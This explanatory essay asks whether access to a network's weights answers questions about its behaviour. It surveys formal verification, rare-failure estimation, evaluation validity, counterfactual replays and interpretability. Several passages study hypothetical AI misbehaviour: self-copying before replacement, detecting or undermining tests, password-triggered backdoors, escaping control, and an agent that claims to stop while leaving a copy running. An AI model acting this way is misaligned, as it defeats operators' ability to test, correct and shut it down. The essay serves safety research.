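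One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this is weak evidence that the problems are easy. The α,β-CROWN team had also left out most images with known counterexamples, so a verifier that gives false proofs might go undetected on this set, as Kaulen and colleagues point out. Elsewhere in the competition, the organizers counted 10 of ACT's answers as incorrect.

Deployed language models are much bigger. Llama 3 8B, a small one by current standards, has about 58 times as many weights as VGGNet16 and 100,000 times as many as the largest of these vision transformers. Some open models have a trillion weights.

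Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way that correctly classified 84% of test images from a standard set of small photographs. For 66% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes four times as large classified only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. Even for networks like these, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of 60,000 problems within the limit of about 17 minutes each.

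A proof may also describe a slightly different network from the one that runs, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues therefore accept a counterexample as conclusive only if it works when they run the network in one fixed software environment, and they acknowledge that borderline cases could turn out differently in another. Verifiers also have bugs, and even the competition's winner gave one incorrect answer, on a set of problems that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. A long-term goal of the competition is for verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

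### From pixels to words

Text can't change gradually the way an image can, because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. Verifiers avoid this problem by working with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or sentences.

One set of competition problems concerns small networks that screen messages, for example to detect when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence and found the smallest box containing all their embeddings. Each problem is to determine whether the screening network classifies every point in that box correctly. The winner proved that it does for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

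Both kinds of result are hard to interpret. A proof doesn't cover the language model that makes the embeddings, or a new paraphrase whose embedding falls outside the box. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar methods to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. They let the embedding of every token in a text vary slightly and calculate how much the model's behaviour could change. But the variation is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the only text it covers is the original, which anyone could run. Their results for the whole model also rely on an error estimate from sampling, with a safety margin, instead of a complete proof.

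In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a region that does contain other texts. For each word in a sentence, they take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of the word's synonyms. Together, these regions cover every combination of synonyms, so the verifier doesn't have to list them. However, current verifiers can't carry these regions through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff apply the verifiers to one layer at a time.

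Better verifiers would solve only part of the problem, because the properties to be proved are often false. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's most likely next token changed for 21% of paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym, so nobody could prove that the model's prediction stays the same for those sentences.

### How an explanation can shorten a proof

General-purpose verifiers don't require an understanding of how a network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues investigated whether such understanding makes proofs shorter. They trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers.

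There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

In a simplified version of such a proof, suppose copying the largest number gives the right answer a lead of at least 5 points over every other answer. If each of the other three numbers can reduce the lead by at most 1, the lead is always at least 2, and the model is always right. To find these limits, we only need to check each possible largest number with each possible smaller one, at most 4,096 pairs.

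This calculation gives a looser bound on the lead. Suppose each of the other three numbers could reduce the lead by 2, but never all three on the same input. The model would still always be right, but our calculation would give a lead of only 5 − 6 = −1, and the proof would fail. A proof that checks every combination would succeed, but it would be much longer.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Their main obstacle was the small, patternless errors that the explanation did not account for. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and the losses add up from one step to the next.

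Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the idea to small networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. For 45% of the networks, they used their explanation to prove that accuracy was at least 95%, in about a third of the time it would take to check every input. The saving is modest, but explanations from earlier studies hadn't produced any useful guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues' work is a more recent step in this direction, since its main purpose is to check explanations of individual parts of a model. One of their examples shows how a known fact about the network can tighten a bound. Suppose a model gives three tokens attention in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But attention always adds up to 1, and the third token gets at least 0.2, so the first two share at most 0.8. Since the first gets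 at least 0.5, the second gets at most 0.3, so the first always gets the most.

Proofs about small changes to a model's inputs have distinguished two parts of GPT-2 that earlier researchers had given the same label because both seemed to detect repeated words. Under very small changes to the embeddings, one part provably kept attending to the same word in all 60 test sentences, while the other provably did so in only 1.7% of cases. An explanation based on particular inputs may therefore fail on inputs very close to them.

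Many explanations of language models have a further weakness, because they describe a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to calculate an upper limit on how far such an imitation could differ from the original when synonyms replace words. Using the verifier's results in training reduced this limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features, which people read as the explanation, provably stayed in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff think this is probably because GPT-2 itself isn't very stable when synonyms replace words.

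The models that researchers fully understand are still tiny. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, released a collection of small trained networks called AlgZoo. The largest one that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed.

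### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

A developer who can't prove that a model never does something may still be able to estimate how often it does. In 2024, ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of doing this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4 billion times. Each method was limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be very useful.

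One approach searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then uses importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier, to correct for how unusual those inputs are. Suppose the search finds a group of inputs on which the output appears 1 time in 100, and these inputs are a million times more common in the search than in ordinary use. After reweighting, they add 1 in 100 million to the output's estimated probability. The other approach records how far the rare output's score falls short of the winning score on ordinary inputs, fits a curve to those shortfalls, and uses the curve to estimate how often the shortfall would disappear. This method doesn't require finding an input that produces the output.

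Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better. But importance sampling can count only the failures its search finds. If a model misbehaves only after a secret password, a search that misses the password will underestimate the probability of failure. ARC has since tried to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights and structure. In 2025 it set the goal of making these estimates at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. AlgZoo is a set of test cases for this goal, and its 432-weight network shows how difficult the goal may be to reach.

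Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested a method for full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each query in a small test, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show the behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one specific text, they can calculate p from the model's token probabilities, so even a query that never produced the text is informative. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and look at the highest scores. In this upper tail, the score tends to rise by about the same amount each time the share of queries above it falls tenfold, so they can extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

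For example, suppose a test of a few thousand queries gives the first two rows of this table. The last two rows continue the pattern.

| Share of queries that score higher | Score | Probability of the behaviour at that score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | About 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | About 7% |

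A developer whose worst test query had a few chances in 1,000 of causing a failure would then expect one with about a 7% chance among the first 100,000 queries. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts this accurate can show that a model needs more work, but they can't guarantee that it is safe. A forecast can also miss a separate group of queries with much higher scores if none appeared in the test.

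### A million clean tests

If a developer assumes nothing about the network's structure, she can still use simple statistics. Suppose she runs a model on a million inputs and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean result is $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000003.$$

If a tester runs a model on a million inputs sampled at random from its expected use and sees no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, because a higher rate would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time. At a billion uses a day, a rate of 3 in a million would mean 3,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, she would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

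The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so it works for models that no verifier can handle. But it requires test inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the inputs in real use. Suppose the shop's assistant fails on a kind of message that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the messages customers send, but only 1 in 100 million of the messages testers write. A million tests would have a 99% chance of finding no failures, yet a billion customer messages a day would produce about 100,000 failures a day.

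So the environment matters here too, because the inputs come from it, and it can change after testing. If a customer finds a wording that gets her an undeserved refund and posts it online, a message that was extremely rare may become common within days.

### Whether tests resemble real use

Many safety tests for language models are questionnaires that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, often with a list of answers to choose from. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are unlikely to be representative of what an agent built on the same model would do.

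Their example is an AI that works inside a company and is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the AI is told that it will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in that position would instead receive a fire-safety policy, a list of files, a stream of chat messages about lunch and an email that mentions a new model. It would have to work out for itself that it was about to be replaced and that it could do something about it.

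The possible actions differ too. A model answering a questionnaire picks "yes" or "no", whereas an agent may be able to do anything a person can do with a keyboard and mouse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that an agent interacts with its environment over time and that the software around the model changes how it processes information.

Questionnaires of this kind also assume that a model can, and usually does, report its own counterfactual behaviour accurately. Knowing the weights doesn't justify this assumption. The shop can run the network to find out exactly how its assistant answers "Would you ever refund more than £100?" But that question is a different input from a conversation with an angry customer who has lost £150, and the network may compute something quite different for each.

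Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and treat the size of the gap as an open empirical question. Even when evaluators test a complete agent, they have to assume that its behaviour in the tested situations carries over to others. It might not, for example because the model may detect that it is being tested.

Replaying recorded conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT, narrows the gap between testing and real use, because real users wrote the messages. But if the real failure rate were five times the tested one, as their results suggest it could be, the limit of 3,000 failures a day would become 15,000. Recorded conversations also can't include requests that people will make only after a model gains a new ability.

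### Inputs that nobody can safely test

Some inputs may be too dangerous to try. In an essay on giving AIs safe motivations, the philosopher Carlsmith considers situations in which an advanced AI could really escape human control if it tried. Developers who put an AI in such a situation are relying on it not to try. They can't test this directly without taking the risk, and if the AI does try, they may not get a second chance. They therefore have to infer how the AI will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes."

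Five further difficulties make this harder:

- Developers may be unable to judge behaviour even on safe inputs, for example whether an AI is being honest.
- They may recognize bad behaviour but be unable to train it away, as with the tricks people use to get round models' safeguards.
- Some inputs would be safe to test but aren't available. Nobody can yet show an AI real evidence that someone has cured cancer.
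- The AI may try to undermine the tests.
- Nobody understands the AI's internal processes well enough to predict its behaviour from them.

A developer with the weights could run the network on a dangerous input in a sealed computer, without any real tools, and see what it chooses. But an exact answer requires the exact input, and she has to invent the input because the situation hasn't happened yet. If the AI can tell invented situations from real ones, it could behave well in every test and badly in the real case. This is the same problem as with the h3 network, except that here the difference between the tested and untested inputs determines the AI's behaviour.

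Carlsmith doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People are often confident about behaviour they have never tested. They trust that a close friend wouldn't kill them if given the chance, for example, and engineers landed people on the Moon without a full rehearsal. An AI also needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, which is a much weaker requirement than the all-inputs guarantees that verifiers aim for.

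The essay's main reply is that developers can study AI behaviour far more thoroughly than psychologists can study people. They can test a model on a vast range of safe inputs, cheaply and at computer speed. If it does something worrying, such as blackmailing someone, they can vary the situation one detail at a time to find the cause. They can also repeat all the tests after each change to the training. Carlsmith hopes this data will support theories that predict how a model will behave in new situations, and thinks AIs may soon be tested more extensively than even the people whose trustworthiness matters most.

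Correct predictions about situations that weren't used to build a theory are good evidence for it when the differences between situations are accidental. They are much weaker evidence if the AI is deliberately behaving well to pass the tests. Carlsmith therefore treats preventing such deception as a separate step that has to come first, and expects several of the possible methods to be fallible. If developers do prevent it, they can study how behaviour changes between one set of safe inputs and another, and use what they learn to predict how it will change between safe inputs and dangerous ones.

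There is already some evidence of successful generalization. In his later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that image classifiers make strange mistakes on specially designed pictures but are still reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training data. Current language models also behave fairly well in many situations that their training didn't cover. Carlsmith argues that anyone who counts the failures as evidence should count these successes too. However, an image classifier doesn't gain anything by passing a test, so its record is weak evidence about an AI that might. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down opportunities for power if they are smarter than people and have strange motivations.

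## Whether replaying the network answers the question being asked

A replay shows what a model would have written if particular words had been different. People often ask other questions, such as what the model would have done if the user had been another sort of person, or if the model had believed or wanted something different. To answer these with a replay, they have to turn the question into a particular prompt or particular activations (the numbers a network's units output during a run), and they can't read from the weights how to do that.

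### Had the user been a doctor

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "How many of these pills is too many?", and the assistant refuses to answer. An investigator who wants to know whether it would have answered if the user had been a doctor can replay the request, but she has to choose what to change.

| How a doctor might have written | Result of the replay |
| --- | --- |
| The same words | Refuses |
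| The same words, after "I'm a doctor" | Refuses |
| "What is the toxic dose in adults?" | Answers |
| No message, because she already knows the dose | Nothing to replay |

Each replay is exact, but they don't all give the same answer. To choose between them, the investigator needs to know how this person would have written if she had been a doctor. If there is a 70% chance that she would have used clinical terms, and she would otherwise have written the same words she did, then there is a 70% chance that the assistant would have answered. If the chance of her using clinical terms is 30%, the chance of an answer is also 30%, though the weights are the same.

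The investigator therefore needs a causal model of how people write. Gat and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, explain that the causal graph determines which other features of a text to hold fixed. Being a doctor affects a person's vocabulary, so the vocabulary should change with the job. Her age may affect both her job and her tone, but her job doesn't affect her age, so her age should stay the same. Adding "I'm a doctor" but keeping the lay vocabulary tests how the assistant treats a claim to be a doctor. A fairness auditor may want to know that, but it can differ from how the assistant would treat a message that a doctor wrote.

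### Invented worlds with known answers

A counterfactual about a real user is hard to check because nobody knows what she would have written. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by inventing the process that produces the texts. One of their three datasets consists of personal statements from job applicants. Structural equations set each applicant's gender, education, work experience and other attributes. GPT-4o then turns these into a statement using two noise variables, a template for the structure and a persona with details such as the applicant's motivations.

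To find out what an applicant would have written if she had been a man, the software changes her gender and recomputes whatever depends on it, such as education. GPT-4o then rewrites the statement with the same template and persona, at temperature zero. A classifier can rate the applicant from each statement, and the difference between the two ratings is the effect of the change in gender.

Toker and colleagues used these known effects to score methods for estimating them. One method is to instruct a language model to edit the original text while keeping certain attributes fixed. Another, called matching, is to find a similar existing text that has the new attribute.

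| Method | Average error (0 is perfect) | Pairs of effects in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing by a language model | 0.55 | 49% |
| Best matching method | 0.34 | 74% |

Editing had done better than matching on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that this was because people had written that benchmark's "correct" answers by editing reviews, and language models imitate such edits well. So asking a language model to rewrite a prompt as if the user were a doctor may produce a convincing text that the user wouldn't have written as a doctor.

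With the causal model in place, investigators can use replays to answer questions about concepts. For example, GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants changed less with race, gender or age than those of three smaller models trained on the dataset. But these answers are correct only for the invented world, and Toker and colleagues don't claim that their equations match the real one. An investigator asking about real doctors still needs evidence about how they write.

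### Predictors that are never "causally interpretable"

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, prove that the class of models that predict a label directly from an image is never "causally interpretable" for questions about what the image shows. A class is causally interpretable for a question if any two models in it that agree on all the observational data also give the same answer to the question.

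In one of their examples, two predictors judge whether a face is attractive. We can suppose that people smile at parties and nowhere else, and that every party has balloons. One predictor looks for a smile and the other for balloons, so they agree on every photograph. Both label a smiling guest as attractive. If she hadn't smiled, only the first would have labelled her differently.

Someone with the weights could tell these predictors apart by editing the balloons out of a photograph. But in another of Hwang and colleagues' examples, knowing the predictor isn't enough. A single predictor labels a face attractive if it has a smile or high cheekbones, and smiling affects how high the cheekbones look. Whether a smiling person with high cheekbones would still have received the label if she hadn't smiled depends on how her cheekbones would have looked. Two models of faces can contain the same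 predictor and fit the same data, yet give different probabilities that she would still have received it. The doctor's vocabulary causes the same problem.

Hwang and colleagues also prove that the predictors that avoid the problem are those that use only the feature in question and features it doesn't affect. For questions about smiling, such a predictor can use the smile and the person's gender, but not the cheekbones. Leaving features out usually makes predictions less accurate, and it did in their test with images of coloured digits. A language model can't easily leave features out, because it reads the whole message, including every word that the writer's profession might have affected.

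### From activations to beliefs

Questions about beliefs and goals require changes inside the network. Forcing a unit to output 1 has an exact result, as in the small network earlier. But to find out what an assistant would have done "had it believed the customer was lying", an investigator first has to work out which activations, if any, amount to that belief.

Geiger and colleagues point out that explaining a model in terms of weights and units is easy but doesn't help people understand it, and that explanations in human concepts are hard to trust because they are easy to invent. The later paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three criteria for whether an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the state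 to be wrong. A pattern of activations that appears whenever a customer lies meets only the first criterion. It would meet the others if it also affected the assistant's decisions and sometimes appeared when a customer was telling the truth.

Researchers usually test such a claim with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the network into another. The researchers first propose a simple algorithm that has the concept as one of its steps, and map that step to activations in the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

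### Causes that single changes miss

A simpler approach is to change one component at a time and see whether the output changes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains how this can go wrong. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it, removing one rock changes nothing. Someone who tests one rock at a time would conclude that neither broke the bottle.

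In the version of the small network with two identical copies of h2, removing either copy on the input (1, 0) leaves the network inactive, but removing both makes it act. An investigator who removed one copy at a time and looked only at the decision would miss the role of both copies, but one who looked at y would see y rise.

Mueller accepts that the effects of components in neural networks usually add together, so each component has a measurable effect. As of 2024, nobody had shown that large language models contain pairs of components that are fully redundant while both are active. But researchers had found backup components, which take over only when another component fails. Testing components one at a time would find the main component and miss its backup.

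Chains of causes create another difficulty. In an example Mueller takes from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a word in a prompt may activate one component, which changes another, which affects the answer, yet the model might have given the same answer without the word. An investigator can't infer the word's overall effect from the separate links, so she has to rerun the whole model without the word.

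Mueller recommends testing on varied inputs, activating components as well as removing them, and changing several components at once. Testing every combination is impossible in a large network, but Mueller concludes that counterfactual tests are probably still the most practical basis for studying networks, as long as researchers interpret the results carefully.

### Many explanations of one known network

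Even exhaustive testing may leave several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the xor of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to list possible explanations and test each one.

Researchers found 85 parts of the network that could each compute xor perfectly without the rest. The units in each part could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers also started with two algorithms for xor and searched the network for places that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

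The answer to a counterfactual question can depend on which algorithm we say the network implements. For example, xor can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Suppose both inputs are on, so the output is 0, and we ask what the network would have output if it hadn't detected that both were on. In the first algorithm, "both are on" is a step, and changing it to false makes the output 1. The second algorithm has no such step, so the question has no clear meaning. If both algorithms fit the network perfectly, knowing every weight doesn't settle which one to use.

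When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These networks are tiny, and large language models may behave differently, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale has to show why it would.

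Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups all the mappings that lead to the same interpretation. If two mappings place the same algorithm in different units, an investigator who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses can ignore the difference. But to change one of the network's beliefs, she has to know which units to change.

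Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour well. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities and make identical predictions. The reply is a good one for questions about outputs, since any explanation that predicts them correctly will do. But when a question is about a belief, the choice of explanation determines what the question means.

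### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, if the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps can be as complicated as we like. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations in every layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has activations that lead to it.

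The mapping can do this by acting as a lookup table. Because each input produces different activations, the mapping can identify the input, compute the algorithm's output, and choose activations that produce that output. The match then comes from the mapping, so it isn't evidence of how the network works.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. In one task, a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". They took language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and trained complex mappings from their activations to a simple algorithm for it. The interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, so by that measure alone, an untrained model appeared to follow the algorithm perfectly.

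### Ways to narrow the choice

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Many researchers allow only linear ones, because evidence suggests that networks often represent a concept as a direction in their activation space. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress at the task. This makes linear mappings more informative than the complex ones, but there is evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, which a linear mapping would miss.

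Another remedy is to test explanations on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy fell sharply, as a lookup table's would. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should decide which mappings to allow based on how well the resulting explanations generalize and predict.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear mappings can mislead too. A simplified version of one of its examples uses two numbers inside a language model, g and n. The number g is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and it has no effect on anything. The model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive.

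For "The man next to the counter", both g and n are −1. If we change g to 1 and keep n fixed, the model still writes "is". But we can also describe the same state using g and the difference d = n − g, which is 0 here. If we change g to 1 and keep d fixed, then n = g + d = 1 and the model writes "are", so a gender signal that the model never uses appears to control the verb. Both results are exact, but the weights don't determine which description to use.

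Sutter and colleagues found a similar illusion in a more realistic case. Llama 3.1 8B can add two-digit numbers, and a natural hypothesis is that it has an internal "carry the one" signal. They found a linear mapping that seemed to control this signal. For example, switching off the carry in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions like this usually worked.

But the mapping had joined two separate directions. One distinguished sums that need a carry from sums that don't, while the other moved the answer up or down by 10. When Sutter and colleagues removed both directions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition apparently didn't depend on them, although other parts of the model may have compensated, as Mueller's backup components do. The same carry signal could also be linked to changes in the answer other than 10.

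These extra tests narrow the choice of explanations, since one exposed the lookup table and another cast doubt on the carry signal. But nobody has shown that they leave only one explanation of a large model. An investigator who finds a direction for "the customer is lying" should at least check that it works with new customers and new wordings, and that removing it impairs the assistant's ability to spot lies.

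### Would the model have accepted being shut down?

Suppose an AI agent spends a night moving a company's data to a new database. At 2 a.m. an operator considers shutting it down but lets it finish. The next day, the company asks whether the agent would have accepted being shut down.

The question doesn't specify the prompt that would have told the agent about the shutdown. The operator might have typed "Stop now", or the agent might have read an email about its replacement. The prompt also depends on the reason for the shutdown. If the operator had wanted to stop the agent because of its mistakes, she would probably have complained about them earlier, and the replay should include those complaints. The company can remove some of this uncertainty by asking a more specific question, such as what the agent would have done if the operator had typed "Stop now" at 2:00 and everything before had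 been the same.

With that prompt and a complete record, the company can calculate the agent's next action exactly. It still has to decide what counts as accepting, because an agent can accept in words, by writing "Stopping now", and still leave a copy of its program running.

Suppose the company didn't record the random numbers. It calculates that the agent would have stopped at once with probability 0.6, and otherwise would have asked the operator for ten more minutes. If the operator had refused, the agent would have stopped with probability 0.9. If she was certain to refuse, the probability that the agent would have stopped without the extra time is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. If she was certain to agree, it is 0.6. The weights can't narrow this range, because they don't determine how the operator would have responded.

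**The range of situations.** A question about "Stop now" at 2:00 covers one situation. If the company asks whether the agent would have accepted a request to stop however the operator worded it, replays can find a counterexample but can't check every wording.

### A standing disposition

The company may really want to know whether this is the kind of model that accepts being shut down. That question concerns a disposition, meaning how the model tends to behave across many situations, including ones that haven't happened yet.

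| Part of the question | Do the weights settle it for one incident? | Do they settle it for a disposition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt | No, it depends on how the request would have arisen | No, it depends on which requests count |
| The agent's run | Yes, with a complete record | Yes for each run, but there are too many to compute |
| The environment's responses | No, though the company can restore some software | No, though averages may be enough |
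| The range of situations | There is only one | No, people have to choose it |

An exact replay of the night in question is now only one data point. But the company no longer needs to know what this operator would have said or which random numbers the sampler would have used. If the agent stops in all of 1,000 situations drawn at random from those it will face, the company can be 95% confident that it would fail to stop in less than about 0.3% of all the situations it will face.

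The choice of situations can change the answer. Suppose the agent accepts 99.9% of shutdowns when it is idle but only 80% when it is halfway through a task. With the same weights, it accepts about 99% overall if 5% of shutdowns come in the middle of a task, and about 90% if half of them do. If the company means that the agent *never* resists, it needs a proof that covers every situation rather than a percentage.

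The company also has to say what it means by "this model". A system with the same weights might accept shutdown under one set of hidden instructions and resist it under another that requires it to finish every task no matter what. A disposition may therefore belong to the combination of weights, instructions and software, and further training could change it.

People who ask about a disposition often also care about the reason for it. One agent might stop because it defers to its operators, and another because it expects to be restarted. To tell them apart, the company could ask what the agent would have done if it had believed the shutdown was permanent. The company can add "This shutdown is permanent" to the prompt, but the agent may not believe it. Or the company can change the activations that seem to represent permanence, but the agent may not use these to decide. Each method shows exactly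 what the agent does after the change, which may not be what it would do if it held the belief. If both methods give the same result across many new wordings, and removing those activations makes the agent treat permanent and temporary shutdowns alike, the company has reasonable evidence about the role of that belief.
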